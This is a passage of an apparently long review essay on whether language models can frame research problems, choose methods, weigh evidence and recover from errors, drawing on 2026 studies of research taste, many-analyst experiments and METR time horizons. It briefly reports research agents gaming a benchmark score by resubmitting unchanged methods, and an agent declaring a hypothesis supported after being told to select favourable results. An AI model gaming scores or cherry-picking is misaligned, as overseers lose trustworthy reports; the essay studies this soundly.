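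Einhorn (1972), in *Expert Measurement and Mechanical Combination*, separated the skill of reading evidence from the skill of combining it. Three doctors examined biopsy slides from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They rated several features of each slide and then the overall severity of the disease. All the patients had since died, so Einhorn knew how long each had survived. The overall ratings had almost no relationship with survival, but the ratings of separate features predicted it when a statistical formula combined them.

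So the doctors had seen the relevant signs but could not weigh them. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes concluded more generally that people are good at picking out what matters and bad at combining information from sources that have no common scale.

The pattern extends beyond those three doctors. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) compared expert judgment with formulas across 136 studies of health and behaviour and found the formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Experts did substantially better in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and they did worse relative to the formulas when they had interviews to draw on. This is a concern for the analyst in the retraining example, who had to weigh interviews against job records.

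These results support the premise that combining evidence is hard for people, but they weaken the conclusion that people will therefore be needed for it. Decades before language models, a simple equation did it better than people. To build such an equation, somebody must decide which features to record and collect many past cases with known outcomes. A city evaluating its first retraining scheme has only one case, which is too few to fit an equation.

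### Recovering from error

Recovery starts with noticing that something is wrong, and experts miss many errors. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?*, inserted nine major errors of method into each of three medical papers and sent the papers to 607 reviewers for the journal *BMJ*. On average, the reviewers reported 2.6 of the nine errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some reviewers probably stopped listing errors once they had found enough to reject a paper, but those who did not recommend rejection found even fewer.

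Changing course is a separate difficulty. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of Experts*, gave strong chess players positions with two winning lines, a familiar one and a shorter, less familiar one. Many players saw the familiar line and missed the shorter one, which comparable players found when the familiar line was not available. The effect lowered their performance to roughly the level of players three standard deviations weaker. In a related experiment, the players said they were looking for something better, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the first idea. The best players were the least affected.

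The familiar line also won in these positions, so it was not a mistake. Abandoning a failing approach could be easier, because failure is a sign that something is wrong, or harder, because the person has often spent weeks on it.

### Can framing be separated from solving?

People often discover what a problem is by trying to solve it. This is the most serious objection to the account so far, which treats framing as a stage before or alongside the real work. Dorst and Cross (2001), in *Creativity in the Design Process*, gave nine experienced industrial designers two and a half hours each to design a litter system for Dutch trains while thinking aloud. The designers explored part of the problem, tried a partial solution, and used what they learned to revise their idea of the problem. Dorst and Cross call this the co-evolution of problem and solution. Several designers, for example, realised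 that much of the litter was newspaper and rebuilt the task around keeping newspapers separate.

The other studies fit this account well. The art students' originality was most closely related to what they changed while drawing. People solved the domino puzzle by noticing a pattern in their own failed attempts, and the graduate student's 61 pages would have been full of such evidence. In the retraining example, the analyst had reason to doubt the records only after doing the calculations and interviews.

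If framing works this way, a person who hands all the execution to a machine may miss the experience that would have improved their question. The predicted division of labour, in which people ask and machines answer, would then lead people to ask worse questions.

But nine people designing alone cannot show that the same person must do both the framing and the execution. Simon quotes a description from the 1920s of how the British navy designed a battleship. The Sea Lords stated in general terms what they wanted, such as speed and armour, and some fourteen departments then worked out the machinery, guns, wiring and boats. When the departments' requirements clashed, they met and agreed on compromises. The navy could divide framing from execution, even for one of the most complicated objects of its time, because problems found during execution came back to the people who could change the specification.

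So a clean division looks unrealistic for new kinds of work, but a division with frequent reports back is possible. How well it works depends on whether the person setting the goals hears about surprises, including small ones that whoever did the work may not have thought worth mentioning. The objection matters much less for repeated work. Simon notes that an architect who uses a standard house design doesn't face an ill-structured problem at all.

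### Is this the hardest work?

The Riemann hypothesis is a clear counterexample to the general claim. Mathematicians had a precise statement of it from 1859, but nobody proved it until Alpöge and Claude in November 2026, as Hadari and Koberda recount. The hard part was answering a question that someone had already posed well.

Simon would probably say that proving it was never a well-structured task, because he says that difficult proofs take ingenuity, which usually means moving beyond the terms in which the problem was first set. But if every task that needs ingenuity counts as ill structured, the hardest tasks are ill structured by definition, and nobody learns where the difficulty in a particular job lies.

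These studies show that people, including experts in their own fields, do these four tasks badly or inconsistently. That is good evidence that the tasks are hard, but very little evidence that they are the hardest part of the work. A study could test that by having the same people frame a job and also carry out a version that somebody else had framed, then comparing how often they failed at each. None of these studies did that.

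The economic argument requires that some people are reliably better than others at these tasks and that employers can tell who they are, but not that the tasks are the hardest. The physics and chess studies suggest that this kind of skill exists and grows with knowledge of a field. The red-card project is less encouraging, because Silberzahn and colleagues found that none of the factors they checked (the analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs and their peers' ratings of their methods) explained much of the difference between the teams' answers.

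## Can language models find and frame problems themselves?

Premise 4 holds only if language models are worse than a competent person at posing problems and steering an inquiry. Several research teams tried to check this in 2026, most of them by studying scientific work. The relevant skill there is called research taste, which is the ability to judge, before results are in, which questions and approaches are worth pursuing.

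### Coming up with research questions

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025. It compared the models' more than 90,000 proposals for new work with what researchers in those areas published between January and August 2026. On average, the proposals reached about 26% of the human level in the sources they cited and 18% in their ideas.

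Zhong and colleagues had a language model summarise every paper and proposal under five headings, including the problem, the approach and the research plan. They counted each part of a human paper as matched if one of the five most similar proposals shared it, and gave rarer parts more weight. By this measure, the proposals covered roughly 2% of what the human papers contained. When they compared the 2026 papers with one another in the same way, the papers covered only about 12% (between 11% and 14%), because two research groups seldom write the same paper.

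Zhong and colleagues conclude that models can find the directions a field is taking but fail to turn them into the concrete approaches that researchers go on to use. People who defend premise 4 usually say almost the opposite, that machines can handle the "how" while people must choose the "what". Part of Zhong and colleagues' evidence is a count of the labels that describe each document's task and method. The table gives these counts for research on automating research, where one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote as many proposals as there were human papers.

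| Who wrote the documents | Different tasks | Different methods | Different pairings of task and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 200 | 268 | 2,871 |
| Model, free to choose | 36 | 103 | 710 |
| Model with a map of the field's common topics | 39 | 114 | 847 |
| Model with an assigned topic | 125 | 191 | 1,734 |
| Model with an assigned topic and a view of other proposals | 192 | 220 | 3,441 |

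The model covered nearly as many tasks as the researchers only when Zhong and colleagues assigned the topics. When it chose its own, it kept returning to the same few, even when given a map of the field. This looks like a failure to choose directions, which fits the usual claim. The model's proposals also matched the specific problem in only 1% to 3% of human papers, while human papers matched one another's problems 19% to 28% of the time. Approaches matched even less often, but this was also true among human papers, because an approach is more specific than a problem. The evidence that approaches are the main bottleneck is therefore weaker than it appears from the summary figures.

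Zhong and colleagues also tested only small or mid-range models: Llama 4 Scout, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and K2 Horizon. None was as capable as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, so the results are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

Proposals can also match human work without being good. The papers a field publishes reflect its fashions and funding as well as its judgment, and an excellent idea that nobody else had would score zero for matching. Eleven reviewers scored 192 documents from 0 to 100 without knowing who or what had written them. Llama 4 Scout had matched the most human ideas of any model, but its proposals got the lowest ratings. The human papers scored 49 overall and the models' proposals 39, with a wider gap for expected success, at 71 against 50. Proposals that resembled no human paper did worst on expected success,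 so few of them were good ideas that researchers had missed. The comparison favours the humans because their papers described work that had already gone well enough to publish. Even so, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 47 overall and scored higher than the papers for soundness and contribution.

A test in political science supports the usual division of labour, in which people choose the questions and models help answer them. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, report that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. This is a high standard, and a model that falls short of it could still pick better questions than a typical researcher.

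Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, tested stronger models than Zhong and colleagues did. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, each read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed small follow-up experiments, sometimes alone and sometimes as a team. Other AI agents then carried out the experiments. Together, three AI auditors and two AI novelty checkers judged 194 of the 415 proposals to be sound, valuable and new. Of those, 73 also went beyond the original paper in a way that AI reviewers thought few researchers would have listed.

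Most proposals built directly on the paper, 44% matched a list of obvious follow-ups, and only 5% opened a new direction. For one paper, all eight attempts by the four larger models began with the same experiment. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol produced two-thirds of the non-obvious proposals that went beyond the paper.

Kanke's study shows that strong models can sometimes find questions that other models rate as worthwhile. It can't show how they compare with people, because no people proposed experiments and models did all the judging. Two of the three auditors were also among the models tested.

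### Choosing between questions

The models in Kanke's study were better at producing experiments than at choosing among them. Each model ranked its five proposals before anyone ran them. Its top-ranked experiment was the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke found no evidence that choosing it worked better than choosing the one the model had written down first.

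Three other teams tested this kind of choice directly. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, showed models two proposals for AI safety research and asked which one experienced researchers preferred. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, described a project's results and asked models to choose between two next steps, one recommended by the project's own researchers and one taken from a similar paper. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Tasteful Agent*, collected 502 points at which AI agents had faced two directions in coding or machine-learning work, then asked other models to pick the direction that had turned out better.

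| Test | Best model's score | Score from guessing | People's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baig and colleagues, 92 pairs | 60% (Claude Fable 5) | 50% | about 77% |
| Trehan and Chopra, 80 pairs | 67.5% | 25% | 61%, where guessing gives 50% |
| Pan and colleagues, 502 pairs | 59.7% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 25% | 98.8%, but after seeing the outcomes |

Guessing scores only 25% on two of these tests because a model had to answer correctly with the options in both orders.

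The 17-point gap in Baig and colleagues' test is the clearest evidence of a human lead, but the human figure covers only the comparisons on which people were surest. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them, spending about six minutes on each. At first the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed the proposals in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgments that researchers felt strongly confident about. It reached 77% after Baig and colleagues also dropped pairs of proposals with similar scores. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

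With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way. Claude Fable 5 scored narrowly above chance, and the other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did not do statistically better than guessing. Those two are among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, so doing well on such tests does not guarantee good judgment of proposals.

Claude Fable 5 chose correctly on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. In those 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same prompt, and models tended to prefer whichever answered it better, although researchers and models had both been instructed in the scoring guide not to focus on that. Removing the prompt raised the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 points. Eighteen pairs are very few, but this is the failure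 that premise 4 describes. The models took the question as given when they should have judged whether the project was worth doing.

Trehan and Chopra's results are much more favorable to the models. Eight models, including GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, agreed with the papers' authors in both orders between 45% and 67.5% of the time. People saw each pair in only one order, so Trehan and Chopra don't compare them directly with the models. But when a model's answer flips with the order, it would agree with the authors half the time if the order were random, so the best model's 67.5% becomes roughly 75%, against 61% for people. The comparison is still loose because the ten participants answered only 23 of the 80 questions.

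It also isn't clear that agreeing with the authors is right, since people choose their next project for many reasons. In 80% of pairs, the authors' suggestion resembled the description of the project more closely than the alternative did, so a program that only compared the wording would have beaten every model.

Pan and colleagues have a firmer standard of correctness, because they know how each direction turned out. Across 14 models, accuracy averaged 62% when the decisive fact was available at the time of the choice, and 21% when it emerged only in later work. Giving two of the models more time to reason made almost no difference. The models may lack foresight, or the right direction may have been impossible to know in advance. Two human reviewers chose a direction for each of 100 sampled questions, then judged again after seeing the outcomes. Their 98.8% agreement with the official answers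 comes from the second round, so it doesn't show whether people could have chosen correctly beforehand.

Models also seem to be lenient judges of research proposals. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 12 leading models assess whether the methods were sound in SoundnessBench, a set of 1,099 real research proposals. According to Kanke, the models were strongly biased towards approval. A person who relies on a model to choose projects may therefore be encouraged to pursue weak ones that should have been filtered out.

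### Investigating a problem somebody else has chosen

Models do best when the problem is fixed and they only have to decide what to try. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this with eight tasks from AI development, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, but a separate model, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. The 24 human experts used the same coding model and had the same limit of 40 hours on one graphics processor, but they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

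Jaffe and Sherburn score taste as a compute multiplier. If the best expert on a task needs 20 hours of computing to reach a certain result and a model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Among the leading models of each period, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the models' final results doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

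Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problem and a quick, reliable way to score each attempt, so the models didn't have to formulate anything. On four tasks, however, they hid the scoring method and left the model to devise its own measure of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and the experts might have lost just as much, since they never attempted the tasks with the scoring method hidden. Still, this part of the study is the closest to real problem formulation, and the models' lead over the experts disappeared there.

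The experts kept one clear advantage in method. The strongest of them measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that variation, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for it.

### Framing ordinary problems

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) examined how models approach problems outside research. It compared about 192,000 samples of written reasoning from 18 models with 1,346 transcripts of people thinking aloud. The models most often began building a solution before they had worked out what the problem was. Successful attempts by both people and models started by identifying the relevant features and constraints.

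Li and colleagues then gave models an outline based on the successful attempts. For a moral dilemma, the steps were to identify the conflicting values, list possible resolutions and trace the consequences of each. The strongest models improved by 9.7 percentage points on ill-posed problems and 18.8 points on dilemmas, while weaker models got worse. This suggests that the strong models could frame problems but did not do so unprompted. A better default prompt could supply much of what was missing, which might leave less paid work for people who frame problems for models. The study first appeared in November 2025, and newer models may frame problems without being prompted.

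How a person words a problem also matters when the problem is already well posed. In *Same Task, Different Statement*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite problems in mathematics, logic and coding without changing the answers. Some rewrites spelled out the intermediate steps, some recast the problem as a different type of task, and some removed the story. Eight models, mostly small or old ones such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1, solved between 44% and 64% of the original problems. When a problem counted as solved if any version of it led to the right answer, their scores rose to between 80% and 86%.

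That is an upper limit, because nobody knows in advance which version will work. When Zhang and colleagues let GPT-4o choose a rewrite based on the problem's text, accuracy fell by 5.6 points. A simple rule learned from earlier problems, which matched each type of problem to a type of rewrite, raised accuracy by 11 points on the new problems it selected for rewriting. As in Kanke's study, a model could write something useful but not identify it. Here, though, a fixed rule did some of the selection without a person judging each problem.

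Most requests that people type into a chatbot are missing something. A model that frames problems well would work out which missing details matter and ask about those. On its page *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI says the model fills in routine gaps from context and asks focused questions "when the answer could change the outcome", but this is a company's description of its own product. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solves extremely hard problems but finds it extremely hard to work out what the user wanted. Mowshowitz draws on users' reactions, most of them negative, and unhappy users may be the most likely to comment. If the pattern is real, models can get better at solving problems without getting better at understanding requests, and users who can state exactly what they want have an advantage.

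### Working out the rules of an unfamiliar game

GPT-6 Astra's best result is on ARC-AGI-3, a test from the organisation ARC Prize that consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. A player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things out, and then reach the goal. About 500 members of the public tried the games, and people could solve every one. According to R&D World, the best score by a leading AI system at the launch was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6.

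ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9% on the organisation's semi-private games. In a run at the highest reasoning setting, the model also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. That median excludes people who didn't finish the level. ARC Prize had expected efficient learning to remain a human advantage even after AI could solve the games.

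These figures come from a setup in which OpenAI's own software preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves. In ARC Prize's standard setup, where the model has only the notes it chooses to keep, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still far above the scores of models from a few months earlier.

So language models can work on some problems that nobody has explained to them. But these games are not fully ill-posed, because the designers fixed each game's goal and the player has to discover it. The mayor's question about the retraining scheme has no hidden goal, so somebody has to choose one. ARC Prize accepts that its games have closed-ended goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

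### Is the gap one of kind or of degree?

Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg argue in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024) that the remaining gap reflects a basic difference between models and people. In their view, language models make predictions from existing data, whereas people reason from theories about causes and can therefore hold beliefs that the data do not yet support. Their main example is heavier-than-air flight. Much of the evidence in the nineteenth century suggested that it would not work, but some people had a causal theory of how it could, so they knew which experiments to run. Cohen's thought experiment about Mandelbrot and the coast of Britain expresses a similar intuition.

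If Felin and Holweg are right, models should cluster around what people have already written, and making them bigger or running them longer should do little to change that. Some results fit this prediction. Zhong and colleagues found that writing up to 17 times as many proposals barely brought the models closer to human research. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' official submissions, and it found no components new to the literature. But it found none in the human experts' submissions either, so the test shows no difference between the two groups.

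ARC-AGI-3 is harder for Felin and Holweg to explain. Astra formed hypotheses about unfamiliar worlds, acted to test them and revised its understanding of the rules, which is close to the directed experimentation they attribute to people. They could fairly reply that a small game with fixed rules is nothing like the history of flight, but then the difference is one of how large and open the problem is.

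The opposing view is that taste is a skill like any other, and that models will acquire it with training. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model trained on 700,000 matched pairs of papers, with citations as the measure of which idea was better. The model judged papers more accurately than GPT-5.2. Pan and colleagues showed a model the outcome of each decision, had it explain the better choice, and trained a second model on its explanations. The second model made better decisions on new tasks and completed more coding tasks from start to finish.

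If this view is right, the gap should shrink with each generation of models and with targeted training, and it should close first where results arrive quickly. Jaffe and Sherburn measured rapid gains, as this view predicts, but scores on Baig and colleagues' test were flat, although the team thinks future models could catch up. Citations are also a flawed training signal because, as Trehan and Chopra point out, they reflect the fame of authors and laboratories more than the quality of research. A model that learns from them may learn what a field already rewards, which would help it predict the next popular paper but do little to help it spot a neglected question.

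An experiment could separate the two views better than any of these studies does. Researchers could train a model on the outcomes of decisions in several fields, then test it in another field on cases where the successful choice went against the published evidence of the time. If the difference is one of kind, the model should keep choosing what the evidence favored, however much training it had. If taste is trainable, at least some of the skill should carry over to the new field. In that case, Agrawal and colleagues' assumption that AI does not affect people's advantage in spotting opportunities would hold only until somebody collected the training data.

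## Can language models choose methods, combine evidence and recover from error?

After a problem has been stated, someone still has to choose a method, weigh evidence and fix mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5 beat Jaffe and Sherburn's experts at some of this work, but it had a fixed problem and a quick score for every attempt. Most work doesn't come with such a score, so it matters a great deal how much the model's success depended on it.

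### Choosing a method when there is a score

The best evidence that AI agents can choose methods comes from AI safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for ways to train ten bad habits out of small language models. The habits included deception, making claims that a source doesn't support, and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

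For each habit, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of results so far, proposed a training method, and spent about half an hour training the small model with it. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks (standard tests) and disqualified any method that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

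Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, and gave each up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten habits. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while the human researchers closed 20%.

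However, the researchers had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents tested about 150 methods per habit, so Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. Suppose the agents' ideas were no better than people's on average, and both varied in quality along the same bell curve. People proposed roughly four ideas per habit, and the best of four would typically be about one standard deviation above average. The best of 150 would be about 2.6 above. A wide search can therefore outperform people without any special talent for choosing methods, as long as there is a reliable way to pick out the best attempt. Kanke's models were poor at ranking their own proposals, but these agents had benchmarks to rank theirs.

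The scoring rule also favoured those who could make repeated attempts. Chen and colleagues multiplied the benchmark results together and took a root, so a method that helped on two benchmarks and did nothing on a third scored zero. An agent could see which benchmark it had done badly on and fix that in the next round, but a researcher with one attempt could not. For three of the seven habits, no human idea that passed the checks scored above zero.

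Some of the agents' lead is luck, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate how good a method is. But for all ten habits, their top methods also improved the models on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues started 30 searches from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own starting point in 30 others, and the two sets did about equally well.

People had chosen and validated the benchmarks, though, and this mattered because the methods agents developed using only one benchmark did not carry over to other tests. Chen and colleagues also caught agents cheating to raise their scores in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier result, which one agent described in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

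Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises a story in *MIT Technology Review* about METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. If a firm can measure success reliably, agents can probably find it a good method, but someone else still has to decide what to measure, which is part of problem formulation.

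### Choosing a method when several are defensible

Many questions have several reasonable methods and no score for judging the results, which is why human research teams reach very different answers in experiments that give them all the same data. Several groups repeated those experiments with AI agents in 2026.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, used the data from Breznau and colleagues' study of whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. They ran Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.7) and OpenAI's Codex (with GPT-5.5) 20 times each, and compared the results with those of 20 human teams picked at random from the original 73. The percentages in the table give each team or run equal weight.

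| | Estimates produced | Significantly negative | No clear effect | Significantly positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human teams | 342 | 22% | 59% | 19% |
| Claude Code | 1,058 | 19% | 77% | 4% |
| Codex | 359 | 23% | 61% | 16% |

Codex's answers had almost exactly the same distribution as the human teams'. Claude Code tried about three times as many analyses and found far fewer positive effects. Neither agent settled on a single standard method, as many people had worried AI would when used in research, but both tended to overlook some options that human teams used. A quarter of the human teams included Eastern European countries, compared with two of the 20 Claude Code runs and one of the Codex runs.

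In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) ran a larger experiment on financial data. They gave 150 Claude agents every trade and price quote for one American share fund from 2015 to 2024 and asked them to test six hypotheses about how trading had changed. The experiment took about 25 hours and cost $1,558. A similar project with people took 343 researchers and 27 person-years of work.

One hypothesis, about trading volume, was vaguer than it looked, as was the question in the red-card study. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found growth of about 6% a year, and those that measured it in shares found a fall of nearly 5%. Both can be true because the fund's price rose.

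The agents also explored less than people. All 150 fitted a trend line to the data, whereas 58% of teams in the human project worked with relative changes instead. Gao and Xiao admit that their instructions may have nudged the agents towards a trend. The choice of method also depended strongly on the model. To measure market efficiency, all 50 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 used one statistic, while 87% of the 100 running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 used another.

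Gao and Xiao then tried to get the agents to agree. Written reviews by other AI agents led 42% of the agents to change a measure, but the spread of answers hardly changed. Showing them the five top-rated reports greatly narrowed the spread among agents using the same kind of measure, but mostly through copying. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. If either measure had been better, the agents would presumably have moved towards it.

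Other studies from 2026 also found that AI analysts reach different conclusions from the same data. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), independent runs on three datasets often reached opposite verdicts on the same hypothesis. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) reanalysed the red-card data and found that 86% of AI analyses and 76% of human ones concluded that referees favoured lighter-skinned players. Human conclusions ranged fairly evenly from weak to strong, while the agents' fell into two tight clusters, a moderate yes and a weak no. Bad analysis doesn't explain the disagreement. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes an experiment by Bertran and colleagues in which 86% of AI analysts' reports passed a separate AI check of their methods, yet conclusions still varied about as much as in the human studies.

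People's choices of method are just as scattered as the models', so these results are little evidence that people choose better. But they show a risk in relying on one model. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, 34 of 35 Codex agents measured trading by the number of shares, so somebody who asked only Codex would have concluded that trading had fallen, with little sign that the answer depended on the choice of measure.

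Because agents are cheap, one way round this is to run every defensible analysis and see how often the conclusion holds. Gao and Xiao built a system that does this and applied it to ten published studies, at a median cost of $56 and about three hours of computing each. For two of the studies, none of the alternative analyses supported the published conclusion. People still set the scope and decide whether a conclusion that holds in, say, 30% of analyses is good enough, but they no longer have to rely on a single method.

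### Turning evidence into a conclusion

Running many analyses leaves somebody with the difficult task of combining conflicting results into one answer. Alizadeh and colleagues tested this step by changing the agents' instructions.

One version of the prompt gave the agent the opinion that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. This barely changed either agent's estimates. Opinions affected the human teams' estimates a little more, since teams with anti-immigration views had produced slightly more negative estimates than neutral teams.

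In another version, the prompt told the agent to try alternative defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates again changed little, with the share that was significantly negative rising from 19% to 26%. But it declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from two. Codex did so in five runs, up from three.

The difference seems to come from whether the agent had committed to a rule in advance. In its normal plans, Claude Code often stated what would count as support, such as significant negative effects on at least four of six outcomes. Under the new instruction, 12 of its 20 plans had no such rule, and it declared support in at least ten of those 12 runs.

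It isn't surprising that an agent told to cherry-pick did so, and nobody gave the human teams that instruction. Still, people who use AI at work often hope for a particular result, and a reader who saw only the final verdict could not have told that it came from nearly the same numbers. A manager may be able to prevent this simply by requiring a written rule before any analysis starts. Writing that rule is part of stating a problem properly, since the rule is a test of success.

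Real evidence is also incomplete. Alizadeh and colleagues asked the agents to reproduce 72 published figures from an earlier study of the same question. When the agents had the original code, they matched every figure exactly, except one misprinted in the study. With only a description of the methods, Claude Code got the direction and significance right 69% of the time and Codex 78%, but they almost never matched the exact numbers.

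The most common cause was missing information. In one survey, for example, an income of 999,996 meant that the person had not answered, and neither the paper nor its supplement explained how the researchers had handled those people. Each run therefore relied on a guess, and the guesses differed. Hardly anyone could do better without the code, but a person on the project might know whom to ask.

Harder mixtures of evidence seem to give models more trouble. METR's update also had models score philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that they did worse than people. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two in the title, which lead its index of general ability. This is a useful check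 on test scores, but Hong judged whole tasks, so the results don't show how much of the failure came from weighing evidence.

### How small errors add up

Long tasks give an agent many chances to go wrong. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and any unrepaired mistake ruins the job, its chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

Now suppose the agent notices and repairs some of its mistakes. If e is the chance of a mistake at each step, r is the share it repairs and n is the number of steps, then

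chance of success = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ.

| Steps | No repairs | Repairs half its mistakes | Repairs nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.7% | 37% |

An agent that catches half of its mistakes does as well as one that makes half as many, apart from the extra steps that repairs take. If each repair takes ten steps, an agent that fixes nine in ten of its mistakes needs about nine more steps on a 100-step job, and those steps lower its chance of success by less than one percentage point.

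A person can correct some of the agent's mistakes. If the agent catches half of its mistakes and a supervisor catches half of the rest, a 100-step task succeeds about 78% of the time, compared with 61% without the supervisor. Human skill at error recovery therefore helps here, but it helps less as the agent catches more of its own mistakes.

### How long a task can agents finish?

METR measures this with a "time horizon". It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then estimates the task length at which an agent would succeed on half its attempts. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, however long the agent takes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's 2025 paper, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. It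 attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability (a lower e in the formula) and a better ability to adapt to mistakes (a higher r), along with better reasoning and tool use.

In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early estimate for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its existing tasks gave unreliable figures above 16 hours, a range the best models had reached. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

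The trend in METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than the exact numbers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A tenfold increase in the horizon also doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between about two and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

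A 50% chance of success is also too low for most jobs. If an agent makes mistakes at a constant rate, the tasks it completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader et al., 2026) cites an analysis by Ord which found that METR's data fit this kind of model, with the tasks completed half the time about four times as long as those completed 80% of the time. Inside companies, the shortfall may be far larger. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) calculates that extrapolating from METR's chart gives task lengths at 80% success that are 33 times longer than OpenAI's own figure for its internal work and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam is comparing different kinds of task, but that is partly his point, since METR chose tasks with clear instructions and automatic checks,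 which real work often lacks.

METR's page also shows where the simple formula fails. GPT-5, an older model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, attempted each task several times. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Random slips would have produced mixed results on almost all of them. On the tasks it always failed, the model probably lacked some knowledge or kept making the same mistake, so trying again would not have helped. To recover, it would have had to change its approach, which even strong chess players find hard when they see a familiar line of play.

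### Do agents notice their mistakes and report them?

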